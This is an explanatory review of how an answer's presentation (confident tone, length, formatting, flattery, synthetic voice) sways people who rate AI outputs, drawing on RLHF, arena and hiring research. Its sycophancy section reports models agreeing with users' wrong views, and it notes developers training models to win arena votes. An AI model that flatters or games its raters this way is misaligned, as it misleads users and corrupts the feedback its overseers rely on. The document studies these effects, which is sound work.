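# Protecting human ratings of AI from presentation effects with methods from structured interviews

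## What human ratings of AI are for and how presentation can distort them

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what those systems write. A human rating is a person's score, label or preference for an AI output, which a developer uses to train or evaluate a model. Developers use ratings because they need to quantify helpfulness and good sense, which no instrument measures directly.

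Raters judge an answer's substance and delivery together, so the delivery can change the rating even when the substance stays the same. This change is called a presentation effect. Psychologists who study hiring have worked on the same problem for decades, because candidates who interview well may still do the job badly. Their main remedy is the structured interview, which uses preset questions and scoring rules. Some of its methods may also work for rating AI outputs.

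### One answer, three uses

Suppose a parent asks whether a seven-month-old baby can have honey, and two models reply. Answer A has a bold heading and warm, confident prose, but it wrongly states that a little honey is fine once a baby eats solid food. Honey can carry spores that cause infant botulism, and doctors advise waiting until the first birthday. Answer B gives the right age in two clumsy sentences that begin with "I think". A rater with a few minutes and no medical training chooses A.

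That click may help to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example prompts and responses. Next, they collect raters' choices between pairs of outputs and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings and gives any answer a single score. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for straying far from its starting point. The click doesn't record why the rater chose A, so a reward model can fit it just as easily by favoring bold headings and confidence as by favoring good childcare advice. Developers then use the reward model to score answers that no person has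 read.

The click can also count as a vote in an arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better reply. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 decisive French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Arenas commonly turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that rates each AI model so that the gap between two ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The vote on the honey question slightly raises the rating of the model behind answer A. On the scale in *RSI Arena* (2026), a gap of 100 points means that the stronger model should win 64% of the votes when the two answers do not differ in style. Zilinskas and colleagues describe such a ranking as a measure of preference, not factual accuracy, but people who read leaderboards may mistake it for a measure of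 accuracy.

A developer may instead ask the rater for a verdict on one output, such as whether answer A is safe or correct enough to show anyone. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how researchers at DeepMind asked raters whether a model had broken particular rules, such as one against offering financial advice. The main measure for such verdicts is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as right. One mistaken safety verdict can let the honey advice reach parents, whereas one careless click does little harm in training or ranking because thousands are pooled.

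### Rating formats and the people who fill them in

The simplest format is one overall score. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked crowd workers to score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. They asked a separate group to mark yes or no for each of ten kinds of error, including factual errors, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. Comparing the two sets showed that refusals lowered the overall score most and factual errors lowered it much less. A developer who saw only an overall 4 for answer A would therefore learn little about the honey.

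In the arena format, raters choose between two answers, so they don't have to decide what a score of 4 means, but their choice doesn't show how much better the preferred answer was. With yes-or-no error labels, raters judge directly whether an answer contains a factual error, which takes more effort because somebody has to check. Some projects use several scales at once. OpenAI, for example, had 15 trained raters score news summaries from 1 to 7 on content coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) later reanalysed these data.

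Many raters of AI come from crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish contrast them with the people who mark essays for large testing organisations, many of whom do this as a career. Rater pools for AI may be smaller, less well trained and less motivated, so a few unusual raters can distort the results more.

Developers now also spend heavily on experts. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, advertised hourly rates from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and that its website claimed payments of about $2 million a day. By August the company put the figure at more than $4 million a day, paid to 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by Mercor's chief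 executive, Foody (2026), claims a network of more than five million experts. That is the vendor's own number, and it is far above the 30,000 people Mercor pays on a given day.

Some of this work has moved from scoring answers to having professionals write ideal ones, with long lists of what makes them ideal. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on the trade, links the shift to a worry in the industry that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. The jobs can also be short. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer describes joining a project planned for 20 hours a week over two months and getting 10 hours a week for two weeks, which left little time to learn a rating standard.

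Experts' greater knowledge doesn't guarantee that they rate answers on accuracy. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 preferences between AI answers from clinicians, who gave written reasons for 153 of them. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. This evidence is limited because nine in ten preferences came with no reason, and detail is a good reason to prefer one answer when both are medically sound.

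### Consistent ratings and correct ratings

Validity is how closely ratings track the quality the developer wants to measure. Reliability is how consistent ratings are across raters or occasions. If nearly every rater picks answer A as more accurate when answer B actually is, the ratings are reliable but wrong. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a less obvious case, in which a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can rate consistently from one session to the next, but on a quality the developer did not ask about. They argue that the field should establish what ratings measure before it works on how to combine them.

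The rater in their example has a vague criterion. In rating AI, a criterion is one defined quality that raters score, such as factual accuracy. Hiring researchers use the same word for the later outcome, usually job performance, that interview scores should predict.

Answer A fails on factual accuracy, and a developer can establish that with a gold label, which is a trusted answer from experts with enough time or from an objective check. The ratings can then be compared with it. In *Play Favorites* (2025), three trained raters labelled each output, and a separate team with more expertise labelled a random sample of 210. The raters' accuracy against these gold labels averaged 91%, and all three gave the same label 81% of the time. Yet their agreement averaged only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Alpha can be low when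 most outputs deserve the same label, because chance agreement is then already high. A developer who looked only at alpha might have thrown away decent ratings. Raw agreement alone is not enough either, because raters could vote unanimously for answer A despite its inaccuracy.

Gold labels can also be wrong. Hosking and colleagues used their own careful labels, on 300 examples for each error type, and acknowledged that these were not strictly unbiased. If the experts also judge confident prose more leniently, their labels will have the same bias as the ratings.

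The halo effect occurs when an overall impression influences ratings of separate qualities. A rater who likes an answer's warmth may rate it higher on accuracy without having checked anything. Hosking and colleagues may have observed the negative version of this effect when they included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. The instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request, so they should have marked these answers down for relevance but not for factual errors. The raters still reported more factual errors in them, and more self-contradictions. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression influenced the other ratings. Confusion about what counts as a factual error could produce a similar pattern, and their data do not rule that out.

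Some raters will not be fooled by answer A. If most are fooled for the same reason, they have a shared bias, meaning they err in the same direction, so averaging their ratings does not remove the error.

### A simple model of a rating

A short equation keeps these ideas apart:

rating = quality + weight × presentation + the rater's own error

Quality is how good the output is on the criterion. Presentation is the output's polish, confidence or warmth, and the weight is how much raters let presentation affect their ratings. For factual accuracy, the weight should be zero. The right weight is less clear for overall helpfulness, because a clear layout helps the reader and to that extent belongs under quality. The rater's own error covers whatever is particular to one person, such as a misread sentence, a bad morning, or a habit of marking harshly or leniently. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish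 found such habits among the 15 OpenAI raters, some of whom were fairly consistently lenient and others severe.

Suppose a developer asks many people to score answer A and averages their scores. Some raters will be harsher than others, and some will misread a line in a way that raises or lowers their score. If these errors are independent and don't favour one direction, they increasingly cancel out as the number of raters grows. But every rater sees the same bold heading and confident prose. If these raise most scores, they also raise the average, however many raters there are. Differences in how much style sways each rater cancel out too, but its average effect remains, so the developer gets a very precise measurement of quality plus style.

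*In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) warns that aggregating votes can amplify a bias that raters share. If the bias makes each rater more likely than not to choose A, every extra rater makes a majority for A more certain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue similarly that in RLHF a persistent shift in one direction can survive aggregation even when raters work independently. They hypothesize that stress among raters causes this shift, but the arithmetic is the same whatever the cause. In early RLHF work quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Anthropic's researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less intensive checking. That hope is reasonable for individual error, the last term of the equation, but not for shared bias, the middle term.

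Correcting for harsh and lenient raters does not remove a bias that all the raters share. The correction compares raters who scored some of the same items, and a shared bias does not make their scores differ.

Arenas try to estimate the weight directly. They give each AI model a term and add weighted differences in measured style, such as length, headers and bold text. According to *RSI Arena*, the public leaderboard Arena.ai has shown rankings adjusted in this way by default since May 2025. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that adjusting for length can also remove some quality, since an answer may be longer because it is more complete. When they compared their adjusted rankings with outside benchmarks, they found no sign that the adjustment measured capability any better. They also did not measure confidence, which is a good part of why answer A was preferred.

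### Why compare raters with interviewers

A job interviewer has perhaps an hour with a stranger who wants the job. The candidate practises impression management, which means trying to shape how the interviewer sees them through words or manner. The interviewer wants to know how well the candidate will do the work, but that shows only months after the hire. A person rating an AI's answer is in much the same position. They have little time, earlier raters' tastes have partly shaped the answer's style, and an error may come to light only when someone acts on it. In both settings people can see delivery directly but not quality, so they use delivery to guess at quality. Hiring researchers have had decades to try remedies and check them against how the people hired later performed.

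Job candidates and AI models differ in two ways that need testing before anyone borrows those remedies. Candidates rehearse, but a developer can train a model against its raters until it produces whatever they reward, and the model gets far more attempts than any candidate. Wu and colleagues mention a prominent criticism of Chatbot Arena, that developers could submit private models trained specifically to do well in its votes. A scoring method that works for well-coached graduates might not work for a model trained this way.

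The other difference favours raters, who can check many AI answers directly, whereas no interviewer can look up how well a candidate will work. For maths and coding problems, people may not be the best checkers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes language models as more efficient and reliable than human annotators there, and recommends giving them tools where the annotators lack the expertise. To check an answer to the honey question, a rater needs only five minutes, a paediatric guideline and an instruction to consult it.

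## How written style sways people who judge AI answers

Style can sway raters even when they are told to check the facts. In a 2023 experiment, Hosking and colleagues told crowd workers to look up claims on Wikipedia or Google, but the workers still missed most factual errors, especially in answers that sounded confident. The experiment is useful because the researchers changed the style of the answers on purpose. Much other research only observes that people like confident or long answers, which they may like because those answers are better.

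### Assertive answers and missed errors

The researchers asked five language models to summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They began most prompts with a style instruction that raters did not see. One instruction asked for an authoritative, assertive and persuasive answer, and another for a cautious, defensive and uncertain one. Two others varied complexity, asking for either long words and technical terms or language suited to a child. One group of raters scored the answers' quality, another marked errors, and a third scored how assertive and complex the answers were. The third group's scores confirmed that the models had followed the style instructions.

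A style instruction might also change how many mistakes a model makes. The researchers therefore used their own 300 labels for each type of error to estimate the true rates. These are the shares of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out answers that refused the request:

| Hidden style instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
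| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Long words and technical terms | 4.4% | 18.6% |

From the cautious to the authoritative answers, the error rate found by the researchers doubled, while the rate reported by the crowd fell by more than two thirds, though even careless raters should report more errors where there are more to find. If every error the crowd reported was real, they accepted about four in ten of the wrong cautious answers and nine in ten of the wrong authoritative ones. A change of tone could therefore more than double the share of wrong answers that get through when a developer uses raters as a safety check.

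The figures are rough. The 300 labels are split among five styles, which leaves about 60 answers per style, so each of the researchers' rates is based on roughly 7 to 15 errors. The researchers were not specialists in the subjects they checked, and they hoped for a particular result. The models are also several generations old, and their mistakes may have been easier or harder to spot than those of current models.

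A deeper problem is that the instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, and the share of outright refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Comparing the crowd with the researchers accounts for differences in the number of errors, but not in their type. If assertive answers contain subtler errors, the crowd would miss more of them regardless of tone.

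More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation between quality and complexity was 0.53. Neither correlation shows that style raised the scores, since good answers may sound more assured. But factual errors carried little weight in the overall scores, so a mistake in an assertive answer did little to lower its score.

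Inattention does not explain these results well, because when Hosking and colleagues inserted answers to a different prompt, raters scored them below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. If a halo effect lowered those answers' marks for factual accuracy, sounding authoritative could raise an answer's marks in the same way.

### Changing the tone and keeping the claims

A cleaner test keeps the claims fixed and changes only the words that express certainty. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker read one everyday moral scenario with a picture, a model's verdict on it, and the model's step-by-step reasoning. The researchers removed a key step from some explanations and added a contradiction or an invented detail to others. They then swapped individual words to make the same reasoning sound hesitant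 ("might", "perhaps"), neutral, or certain ("definitely", "it is evident that"), and checked that the swaps did not change other surface features such as length.

Workers had about 39% lower odds of reporting an error when the wording was confident than when it was neutral. If half of workers would report an error in the neutral version, about 38% would in the confident one. The wording barely changed how much workers agreed with the verdict or said they would trust the system, so a developer who had asked only about agreement and trust would have concluded that tone did not matter.

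This is the best evidence that tone alone can affect error-checking, but the estimate covers sound explanations as well as flawed ones. Confident wording may therefore make people less willing to report errors in any explanation, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad. The kind of error mattered more than the tone. Workers reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction, 39% of those with a missing step, and 15.5% of those with nothing wrong.

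In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) found that more confidence does not always make a text more believable. They passed ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight along a chain of 100 AI agents. Each agent received only the previous agent's message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next. The original texts made the same claims with different levels of certainty, from heavy hedging to "mathematical fact". By the end of the chain, nearly all the differences in certainty had disappeared. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts began between 2.4 and 7.2 and finished close to 4.4.

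About 200 people then read one hedged text and one assertive text, with both either in their original form or after the chain. On a seven-point scale, the chain raised the credibility of the hedged text from 3.78 to 4.42 and that of the assertive text from 3.42 to 4.31. Readers also found the level of confidence in both texts more appropriate after the chain. The original assertive text was, if anything, rated less credible than the original hedged one. Readers seem to have marked down blatant overclaiming and rewarded a measured, professional tone, the style current chatbots produce by default.

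The agents rewrote the texts, so this was not a test of style alone. A companion experiment showed more clearly how much information rewriting could remove. It cut a news article from 195 words to about 50, and readers of the final version answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for readers of the original. Readers noticed that something was missing and rated the short version as less informative. The more credible versions did not make readers more willing to use artificial sweeteners.

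### Length

Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists several other human preference datasets in which people tended to choose the longer answer. These are correlations, so they can't show whether people preferred the longer answers for their length or their substance.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, came closer by reversing which answer was longer. They had 51 practising lawyers judge legal work by Claude Opus 4.6, which they had prompted to write at three levels of quality. In 99.3% of the pairs the lawyers compared, the better answer was also longer. The researchers then brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 pairs they had already judged. The model had rewritten the weaker answer in each pair to be longer than the better one, which was unchanged.

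The lawyers had originally chosen the better answer 70.3% of the time. Once it was the shorter answer, they chose it 43.7% of the time, so a clear preference became a slight preference for the weaker work. A simple model splits the original preference into a part due to length (L) and a part due to everything else (Q), both measured from the 50% that guessing would give:

before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

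after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points. About two thirds of the lawyers' apparent ability to recognise better work was therefore associated with length. With only 12 lawyers, the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 94%.

The calculation assumes that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed. The second assumption is doubtful because a model that has to write more may add useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were right to think better of the new version. The researchers also deliberately kept the differences in quality small so that the task would not be too easy. Length would probably matter less if one answer contained a serious legal mistake.

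The lawyers may have used a rule of thumb, simply noticing which answer was longer. In the original pairs, they favoured the better and longer answer about as often when it was longer by a few hundred words (64%) as when it was longer by a thousand or more (66%). If they had been responding to the extra analysis, a bigger difference in length should have had a bigger effect.

### Formatting and technical language

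The evidence on headings, bullet points and bold text is weaker because it comes from votes, not controlled changes. Zilinskas and colleagues count headers, list items, bold phrases, code blocks and emoji in the answers on the French arena, and also measure readability and variety of vocabulary. The effects of these features are hard to separate. Variety of vocabulary, for example, tends to fall as an answer gets longer, because words recur. A model that uses many headings may also give better answers, and a vote does not show what the voter responded to. An inexpensive experiment could isolate the effect of headings and bullet points by showing half the raters an answer that has them and the other half the same words in plain paragraphs.

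People in such an experiment might not prefer the headings. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific passages with AI paraphrases of them. In interviews with five of these readers, most said they had tried to guess which text came from an AI, mentioning clues such as punctuation and bullet lists. The five were generally negative about AI writing, so for people like them, tidy formatting could count against an answer.

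Technical language had less effect than assertiveness in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues. The crowd reported factual errors about equally often in simple and technical answers, and the researchers found somewhat fewer in the technical ones, so there is no sign that technical language hid factual errors. It may have hidden repetition, however. The researchers found repetition in 15.2% of technical answers and 5.1% of answers with no style instruction, but the crowd marked 3.2% of each as repetitive. Readers working hard to follow the vocabulary may not notice that they have read the same point twice.

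### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them and avoid challenging them. It is only partly a matter of presentation. A model can add praise and warmth to an answer without changing its claims, but agreeing with a user who is wrong changes the substance.

People tend to rate sycophantic answers more highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses about 9% higher in quality than those of a model that did not flatter them. The difference was the same whether they imagined a situation or had a live conversation. They also trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more.

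In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then picked one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic system 54.6% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging system more often said that its advice was the most objective. Participants could apparently tell pleasantness from usefulness when asked about each, but a single preference vote does not separate the two.

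Adding more flattery may not raise ratings further. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and one had no added instructions. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 for respectfulness and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They also trusted the accuracy-first version less than the version with no added instructions (3.73 against 4.26). But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the version with no added instructions.

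A plausible explanation for that null result is that the ordinary model was already sycophantic. On three sets of two-choice questions, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, while a neutral model would agree about half the time. A developer who compares an ordinary chatbot with an even more flattering one could therefore find no effect and wrongly conclude that raters don't reward flattery.

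The ratings ran opposite to accuracy, which was measured in a separate automated test where a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the ordinary version with 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%. This does not show that people prefer false answers, because the participants were discussing matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week, and never saw the factual test. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed tone along with agreement, so people may have disliked the way the accuracy-first version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. In another experiment, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the final emails were about equally good across versions.

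Flattery sways some people but not others. One participant in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) compared an agent that always came round to the user's opinion to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. Another took the agent's change of mind as proof that their argument was strong.

How much of this carries over to paid rating work depends on who wrote the prompt. Arena voters and people who chat with a model themselves write their own prompts, so an answer can flatter their opinions. A contractor who judges an answer to a stranger's question about honey has much less at stake, and may not know which answer the stranger hoped for.

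### Why style persuades

Raters notice an answer's style immediately, but checking its content takes time. Hosking and colleagues paid workers £0.60 to check a pair of answers for seven types of error, and the typical worker earned over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair. In their earlier set of annotations, raters agreed very well on whether an answer was a refusal, which is obvious at a glance (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less well on factual errors, which they had to look up (0.64). The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, and Yang and colleagues suggest that part of this speed may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer.

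Park and colleagues found that error detection stayed about the same when they left out people who had answered quickly, so something besides haste must also make a confident or well-written answer feel right.

One possible explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. People can mistake that ease for a sign that a statement is true. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, found that people were slightly more likely to judge simple statements true when the colour of the print stood out well from the background. Technical language is harder to read, so it should be less convincing. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found that needlessly long words made readers think less of a writer's intelligence. That may be why long words did so little to keep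 the crowd from penalising factual errors.

The evidence on fluency in AI text is mixed. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, readers moderately preferred the AI paraphrases for clarity, as the theory would predict, but they split on trustworthiness, with some clearly favouring the human originals and others the paraphrases. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which some people received structured data and others received the same data with an AI-written narrative. The data raised people's confidence in their own judgements, but adding the smooth narrative did not raise it significantly further. Neither the data nor the narrative made people significantly more accurate.

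Another explanation is the confidence heuristic, a habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), most people preferred an overconfident fictional financial adviser to one whose forecasts were well calibrated. The habit is sensible when people who know more also sound surer. It can help with AI too. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved people's trust, satisfaction and accuracy. But a developer can make a model sound certain with one sentence of instructions, and then its confidence doesn't indicate how accurate it is. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the most confident answers contained about twice as many errors as the most cautious ones.

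A model's confidence can also make raters more confident, which gives them less reason to look up the facts. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,364 people in which seeing a model's answer and its stated confidence appeared to make participants substantially surer of their own answers.

An explanation can have a similar effect, because a reader who has followed an argument may feel that they have checked it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61% to 63%. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right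 or wrong, and made them less likely to ask a follow-up question.

The effect does not always appear. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who received either of two kinds of explanation were no more confident in their decisions than people who received none, with all three groups averaging between 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7. Explanations add content as well as polish, so even the positive results are only indirect evidence about style.

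### Which raters resist best

Professional experience does not reliably protect raters from being swayed by style. The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years in practice, and those who came back for the second round still changed their preferences when the weaker answer became the longer one. They may well be better than crowd workers at spotting legal errors, but nobody tested this by giving crowd workers the same pairs. The researchers' labels in the 2023 experiment don't show that careful people are immune to an assertive tone either, because the experiment treated those labels as correct.

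Park and colleagues cite research in which people's attitudes to AI were a better predictor of how well they detected errors than their demographics were, and those who were favourable towards AI relied on it too much. A developer who recruits enthusiastic users of its own chatbot as raters could therefore be choosing the people least likely to catch the chatbot's mistakes. This is a guess, because the research was about reliance on AI and did not test whether enthusiasts are also more sensitive to style.

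Hosking and colleagues suggest using a selected pool of trained and motivated raters, but did not test this. They did compare two groups of crowd workers. One group checked answers for specific errors before scoring overall quality, and the other scored only quality. The first group's quality scores were more closely related to almost every type of error. Part of this may be consistency, because the same person in that group gave both judgements, and someone who dislikes an answer may both report more errors in it and score it lower. But a checklist may also change what raters pay attention to, even when they are ordinary crowd workers.

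## How voice, delivery and persona sway judges

Speech suits research on presentation effects because researchers can keep the wording fixed and vary only the sound. A synthetic voice, for example, can read the wrong honey answer aloud in many tones.

A listener may like the assistant, trust it, or change their judgement because of it, for example by deciding that honey is safe for the baby. Studies often mix these outcomes, although one can change without the others. In the experiment on confident wording, workers reported fewer errors but said they trusted the system about as much as before. A developer who wants raters to catch mistakes should care most about changed judgements, especially whether people accept more wrong answers.

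### A symptom checker with two voices

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people respond differently to an AI's diagnosis when they hear it in a human-like voice. Each of 81 participants read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, picked one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation, with no text on the screen, and chose again. The researchers had the recommendation agree with the participant's first choice in four cases and contradict it in the other four. In each set of four, two recommendations used a human-like voice with audible breaths and hesitations, and two used a flat, machine-like voice at the same loudness. Apart from the hesitations, the wording was identical.

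Over 648 trials, participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence from 4.46 to 5.42, while contradiction barely lowered it, from 4.42 to 4.34. People who switched to the AI's diagnosis were slightly more confident in it than they had been in their own. Participants took an average of 2.7 seconds to make a final choice after agreement and 6.0 seconds after contradiction.

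None of these results differed detectably between the two voices, so there was no sign that voice affected participants' judgement. Participants did hear a difference, since they rated the human-like voice as warmer, more pleasant and more trustworthy, though not more competent.

This null result is informative for confidence. Agreement raised confidence by about one point more than contradiction did, and the 95% confidence interval suggests that this effect differed between voices by at most about a third of a point.

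The null result for the diagnoses is much weaker. The researchers compared how much contradiction multiplied the odds of switching in each voice. The multiplier was 3.66 times as large with the human-like voice, but the interval ran from 0.34 to 38.99, so the effect could be much weaker or far stronger with that voice. The interval is wide because participants changed only 4 of the 324 diagnoses that the AI confirmed, and the estimate depends heavily on which voice they heard in those four cases.

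The experiment would probably have missed a rise from 43% to 50% in how often people gave way when the human-like voice contradicted them, a difference large enough to matter to a developer. They heard 162 contradictions in each voice. If these trials were independent, which is only roughly right because each person heard several, the margin of error on the difference between voices would be about 11 percentage points.

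The experiment also can't show whether either voice made people worse at telling good advice from bad. The researchers, who are not medical professionals, wrote the cases from an artificially generated dataset and did not score any diagnosis as correct. A voice could make people accept more bad advice and reject more good advice without changing how often they switched overall.

Sixteen participants joined at a live event for a slice of pizza, and the rest came from the researchers' extended personal networks. About 85% were under 35. The comparison is still fair because everyone heard both voices, but older patients might react differently. Participants rated both voices as fairly artificial, so a real human voice might have had an effect.

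### Voices that sound sure and voices that win choices

The same sentence can sound more or less certain depending on how a voice reads it. Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022), in *Where's the uh, hesitation?*, analysed 34 people's ratings of synthetic speech on a slider from "very hesitant" to "very confident". They generated eight sentences beginning with "I think" at three speeds and three pitches, with an "uh" at the start, in the middle or not at all. An "uh" lowered perceived confidence most, especially in the middle of a sentence. Faster and lower-pitched speech sounded more confident, even though the fast versions averaged only 3.8 syllables a second, compared with 3.2 for the slow ones.

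These ratings describe the speaker rather than the claim. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) notes the same limit in most earlier work on vocal cues, where listeners judged how confident a person sounded rather than how certain the information was.

The findings suggest another possible reason for the null result with the symptom checker. Its human-like voice included hesitation sounds, which probably made it seem less confident, while a lowered pitch may have made the machine-like voice seem more confident. If warmth favored one voice and confidence the other, their effects could have cancelled out. The similar competence ratings fit this explanation but don't establish it.

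Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024), in *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, found that a voice could change people's choices. They first had 50 people compare an older synthetic voice, built from recorded fragments of speech, with two newer voices generated by neural networks. The newer voices scored higher for clarity, enjoyment and suitability for suggesting meals. Enjoyment and suitability scores had a correlation of 0.91, so people barely separated how much they liked a voice from how well it suited the job, as the halo effect would lead them to do.

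Another 101 people then chose the more appealing of two meals, four times. For 73 of them, the older voice described one meal and a newer voice described the other, and they tended to pick the meal described by the newer voice. The effect was small to medium, and a difference this large would arise about 3% of the time if the voice made no difference. The older voice spoke at 100 words a minute, much more slowly than the newer voices at 150 and 180, so people may have found its descriptions harder to take in. The result shows that a voice can influence a preference, but because neither meal was a wrong answer, it doesn't show whether a voice can keep people from noticing a mistake.

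Afterwards, participants rated seven possible influences on their choices, and the voice received the lowest rating. Those who called the voice important did not choose detectably more of the meals presented in the newer voices than those who called it unimportant. Asking raters whether a voice swayed them is therefore a poor way to check whether it did.

Speech can be less persuasive than text. *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation* (Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues) reports two preregistered studies, with 343 and 594 people, in which participants were less likely to accept a permission request about their data when they heard it than when they read it. Changing how fast the voice said "Accept" and "Decline" pushed people towards accepting, but the researchers had less control over the effect than they had predicted. The decisions were real, but again had no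 right answer.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, played Mandarin speech to 36 young adults in a neutral synthetic female voice and in versions that sounded authoritative, emotional, friendly, urgent or uncertain. In a question-answering task, people chose a targeted false option 22.7% of the time with the neutral voice and 77.3% of the time with the authoritative one. The emotional voice raised the rate from 27.2% to 81.8%, and the friendly voice raised it from 34.8% to 55.9%.

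These effects are large, but they come from only 36 people and should be replicated before a developer relies on their size. The researchers adjusted some of the text to suit the voices, so the wording was not quite constant, and an option in a striking voice may attract attention just by standing out. The paper's headline figure, a 2,027.6% increase, comes from a shopping task in which the authoritative voice raised a product's share of choices from 2.9% to 61.7%. With so few participants, 2.9% may be a single choice, and one more would have roughly halved that increase.

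The friendly voice also made people more likely to choose one false answer but less likely to trust a different one. In another part of the question-answering task, it lowered people's trust in false information from 4.91 to 4.42 on a seven-point scale, and one participant found it too casual for the subject. The urgent voice lowered trust more, from 4.78 to 3.85. The choice task used claims about politics and the trust task used claims about climate, so the voice may not be the only reason choice and trust moved in opposite directions. But a developer who had measured only trust would have concluded that a friendly voice makes people more careful.

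Task layout may explain why these two experiments found effects on choices and the symptom-checker experiment did not. In the meal task, and apparently in the Mandarin one, options in different voices competed with each other, so the voice could break a tie. The symptom checker gave one recommendation at a time, to people who had already picked a diagnosis. If the layout is the reason, a rater who compares two spoken answers in different voices is more likely to be swayed by voice than one who checks a single answer.

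### How text arrives on the screen

Chatbots usually show text while still generating it, so written answers have a delivery too. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, asked 297 people to imagine they were writing with an AI tool, which then continued a passage for them. The new text appeared at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute, or at 600 words a minute backwards or in random order. The researchers assigned passages to speeds at random and predicted that speed would not affect perceived quality.

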